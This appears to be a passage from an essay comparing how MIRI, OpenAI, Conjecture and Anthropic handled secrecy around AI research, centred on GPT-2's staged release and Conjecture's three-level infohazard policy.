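OpenAI acted on the forecast on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a program trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 could continue a given opening for a page or more. Its results were reasonable about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it also made mistakes such as describing fires under water.

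With *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI released a technical paper, a small version of GPT-2 and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It feared people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what to publish. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

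In May, OpenAI adopted what it called a "staged release", which had not been part of the February announcement. MIT Technology Review described the change as a revision of OpenAI's stance. Each version had more parameters, the values that a model adjusts as it learns, than the last. The February version had 124 million, about 8% of the full number. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported that day.

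Between stages, OpenAI let outside researchers study the larger versions. It also considered how easily people could use each version, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would probably publish something similar. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, though nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Two teams, one at Hugging Face and the other at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted similar staged releases. OpenAI's example therefore influenced other developers without the help of Bostrom's vocabulary.

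The research gave reasons for both caution and release. In one Cornell study, 72% of a group of readers found articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. But in a later Cornell survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that this small difference made it more inclined to publish. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know about every threat.

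Despite this outcome, the delay may have been useful. People may have refrained from misusing the smaller versions because those versions were not good enough, and by November OpenAI's partners had studied the risks of the larger ones. But the delay could not have protected the public for much longer, because other groups could already train such models. Nvidia had trained one with 8.3 billion parameters by August.

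The charter and these three announcements do not use the terms "information hazard" or "infohazard" or mention Bostrom. OpenAI compared its problem to those in biotechnology and cybersecurity, and took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, where it usually means telling a product's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

OpenAI still made several of the judgements that Bostrom's typology is supposed to help with. It treated GPT-2 mainly as a data hazard by publishing the paper but not the full model. It also released a program for detecting GPT-2's output, though it acknowledged that this would help adversaries evade detection. It did not discuss the attention hazard it created by announcing that it had a model too dangerous to release.

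### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published on 29 July 2022, is far more detailed than anything MIRI or OpenAI had announced. Conjecture wanted other organisations to hold it to the policy and to adopt similar ones so that they could share secrets. There was already some demand for such a policy on LessWrong, where Vanessa Kosoy had published "Needed: AI infohazard policy" in September 2020.

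The policy covers only information that might speed up the arrival of AGI. It sorts information into three levels:

- *Secret* information is for specific people, whose names Conjecture writes down.
- *Private* information is for a looser group, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organisation.
- *Public* information is for anyone.

Conjecture applied these levels mainly to whole projects and collections of code, because individual ideas are hard to keep track of. This hides some harmless material along with the dangerous part, but staff have fewer secrets to remember.

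Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, served as "infohazard coordinator", with access to every secret and private project. He and each project's leader chose the project's secrecy level at the start. If anyone asked to make a new project secret, Leahy had to agree unless he could justify refusing. Projects that might conceivably advance AI capabilities were to start as secret.

Making information less secret was harder. A secret project could become private only if all its members and Leahy agreed. Making private information public required the agreement of all the project's members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Hubinger, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth as these outside reviewers, but had not finished recruiting. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), another version of the document, keeps the requirement but names no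 reviewers. Neither version shows whether the outside reviews took place.

Leahy also had the final word when a member objected to sharing a secret with someone new, and he could veto a newcomer whom everyone else accepted. He judged whether a leak was deliberate, which would mean immediate dismissal, but had to explain his verdict to everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy was accused, the next person in the line of succession would decide, possibly with outside help. All staff would review the policy every three months.

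Conjecture used a calculation to justify limiting access to secrets within the company. If each of 30 employees has a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21% (0.95³⁰). Even at 99% each, it is 74%. The calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but it is still a reason to limit access. Soares did not discuss this reason when he argued that closed research would let colleagues share ideas immediately.

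### What Conjecture took from the vocabulary

Conjecture opened its explanation by separating the two meanings of "infohazard". Yudkowsky had done the same on LessWrong two weeks earlier, and Conjecture thanked him, among others, for feedback. Conjecture did not name Bostrom or his paper, so if his ideas influenced the policy at all, they probably did so through LessWrong.

Conjecture's five examples of dangerous leaks resemble Bostrom's categories more closely than its definition does. Code that trains AI faster is a data hazard, and a theory that leads to faster training is an idea hazard. The last two examples involve revealing that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, an already published technique. Conjecture considered this dangerous because it would "attract more attention" to the technique. Bostrom called this an attention hazard. Convergence Analysis had explained the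 concept to the same community in 2020, but Conjecture did not use the name.

Conjecture also addressed Bostrom's two main warnings about suppression. It advised against making public information secret, except in rare cases, because doing so might draw attention to the information. To prevent secrets from becoming a source of prestige, it said that access was "by no means a sign of social status" and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one did not. Soares had not explicitly raised either problem in 2018.

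Conjecture recognised that secrecy could isolate its staff, many of whom socialised mainly with colleagues. Two employees volunteered as confidants, and the company considered ensuring that nobody worked only on secret projects. It was partly worried about leaks, since unhappy employees are more likely to reveal secrets. It also thought it should generally avoid employing people who struggled to keep secrets.

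This attention to Bostrom's concerns is the best evidence in the comparison that the vocabulary may have improved a rule. That evidence is not conclusive, because people can learn that bans attract attention, or that secrets confer status, without reading philosophy. Conjecture referred to the "Streisand effect", a popular name for suppression that backfires, and LessWrong's users had seen an example in the ban on Roko's basilisk.

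Readers who commented on the LessWrong copy of Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* were more concerned about whether the system would work. One warned that decisions by consensus would be slow and that outside reviewers might take months. They also thought Leahy would find it hard to plan if nobody else knew all the secrets, and suggested that two people should know them all. Another reader pointed out that a secret becomes harder to relax as more people learn it, because each of them can veto the change.

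### Comparing the rules

| | MIRI, 2018 | OpenAI, 2018–2019 | Conjecture, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the term in its rule | No | No | Yes |
| Default | Most results stay internal | Publish most research, with exceptions | New projects that might advance capabilities start as secret |
| Who decides on release | Not stated | Not stated | All project members and a strong majority of outsiders |
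| Grounds for release | Usually a specific expected safety benefit | Little added risk, useful applications, likely replication | None stated |
| Review | None scheduled | Public discussion after six months | Every three months |
| Harms considered | Faster progress in capabilities | Fake news, impersonation, spam and abuse | Faster progress in capabilities, including through attention to known methods |

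Conjecture's default rule on secrecy is closer to MIRI's than to OpenAI's. The term cannot explain this, because neither MIRI nor OpenAI used it in their announcements. The dangers the organisations feared explain it better. MIRI and Conjecture feared that an idea might bring AGI closer, and nobody can withdraw an idea or safely test it by releasing a small part. OpenAI feared the misuse of a particular model, so it could release weaker versions and look for signs of harm.

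Conjecture's rule was the most precise about who had to agree to a release, but it included no standard for their decision. MIRI gave a standard, though Soares did not say who would apply it. He recognised that releasing results late gives other researchers less time to build on them and makes it more likely that someone will waste effort rediscovering them, but he set no date for reconsidering what MIRI had withheld.

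OpenAI later made its decisions about models more formal. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a Safety Advisory Group that assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. A board committee, which OpenAI had announced in May 2024, can delay a major release until it is satisfied that safety concerns are resolved. This provides the decision-maker that was missing in 2019, but for models, not research papers. It is also unclear how much power the committee has in practice. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, described the committee in its *Sept 2026 update* (2026) as only "supposedly" able to halt releases.

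### How independent were these groups?

OpenAI is a poor example of a group that had never encountered Bostrom's ideas. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, had worked at FHI, and OpenAI thanked Allan Dafoe, who then led FHI's AI governance work, for comments on a draft. Jack Clark, another co-author, had discussed MIRI's new policy with Axios less than three months earlier. They could have known the typology well without using its terms in public.

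Conjecture had links to both other organisations. It thanked Yudkowsky, Hubinger, Kosoy and Christiano for feedback on its policy. Soares had praised Christiano in 2018 as a leading safety researcher at OpenAI. In June 2019, three years before Conjecture published the policy, Leahy, then a student, announced that he had made his own version of the full GPT-2 model and would release it. He decided to withhold it after talking to staff at OpenAI and to Buck Shlegeris, a computer scientist at MIRI.

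An organisation can write a detailed secrecy rule without using the term "information hazard". In its public handling of GPT-2, OpenAI separated methods from products, weighed misuse against benefits and scheduled a review without framing its rule in Bostrom's terms. Physicists restricted papers on uranium in 1940, decades before Bostrom coined the term. But we can't tell from these cases whether Conjecture would have written a worse policy without it. The organisations also differed in size, purpose and funding, and Conjecture wrote its policy after MIRI and OpenAI had already tried theirs.

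Comparing the same people before and after they adopted the term would be more informative. Anthropic comes close to allowing this, because Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who had all co-written the GPT-2 announcement, helped to found it in 2021. Anthropic later described a formal "infohazard review procedure" for difficult cases. Anthropic decides case by case whether to publish research, weighing the expected safety benefit against the risk of speeding up AI. OpenAI also weighed benefits against risks in 2019, but emphasised the risk of misuse. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the term either, because the founders' concerns may have changed as AI became much more powerful.
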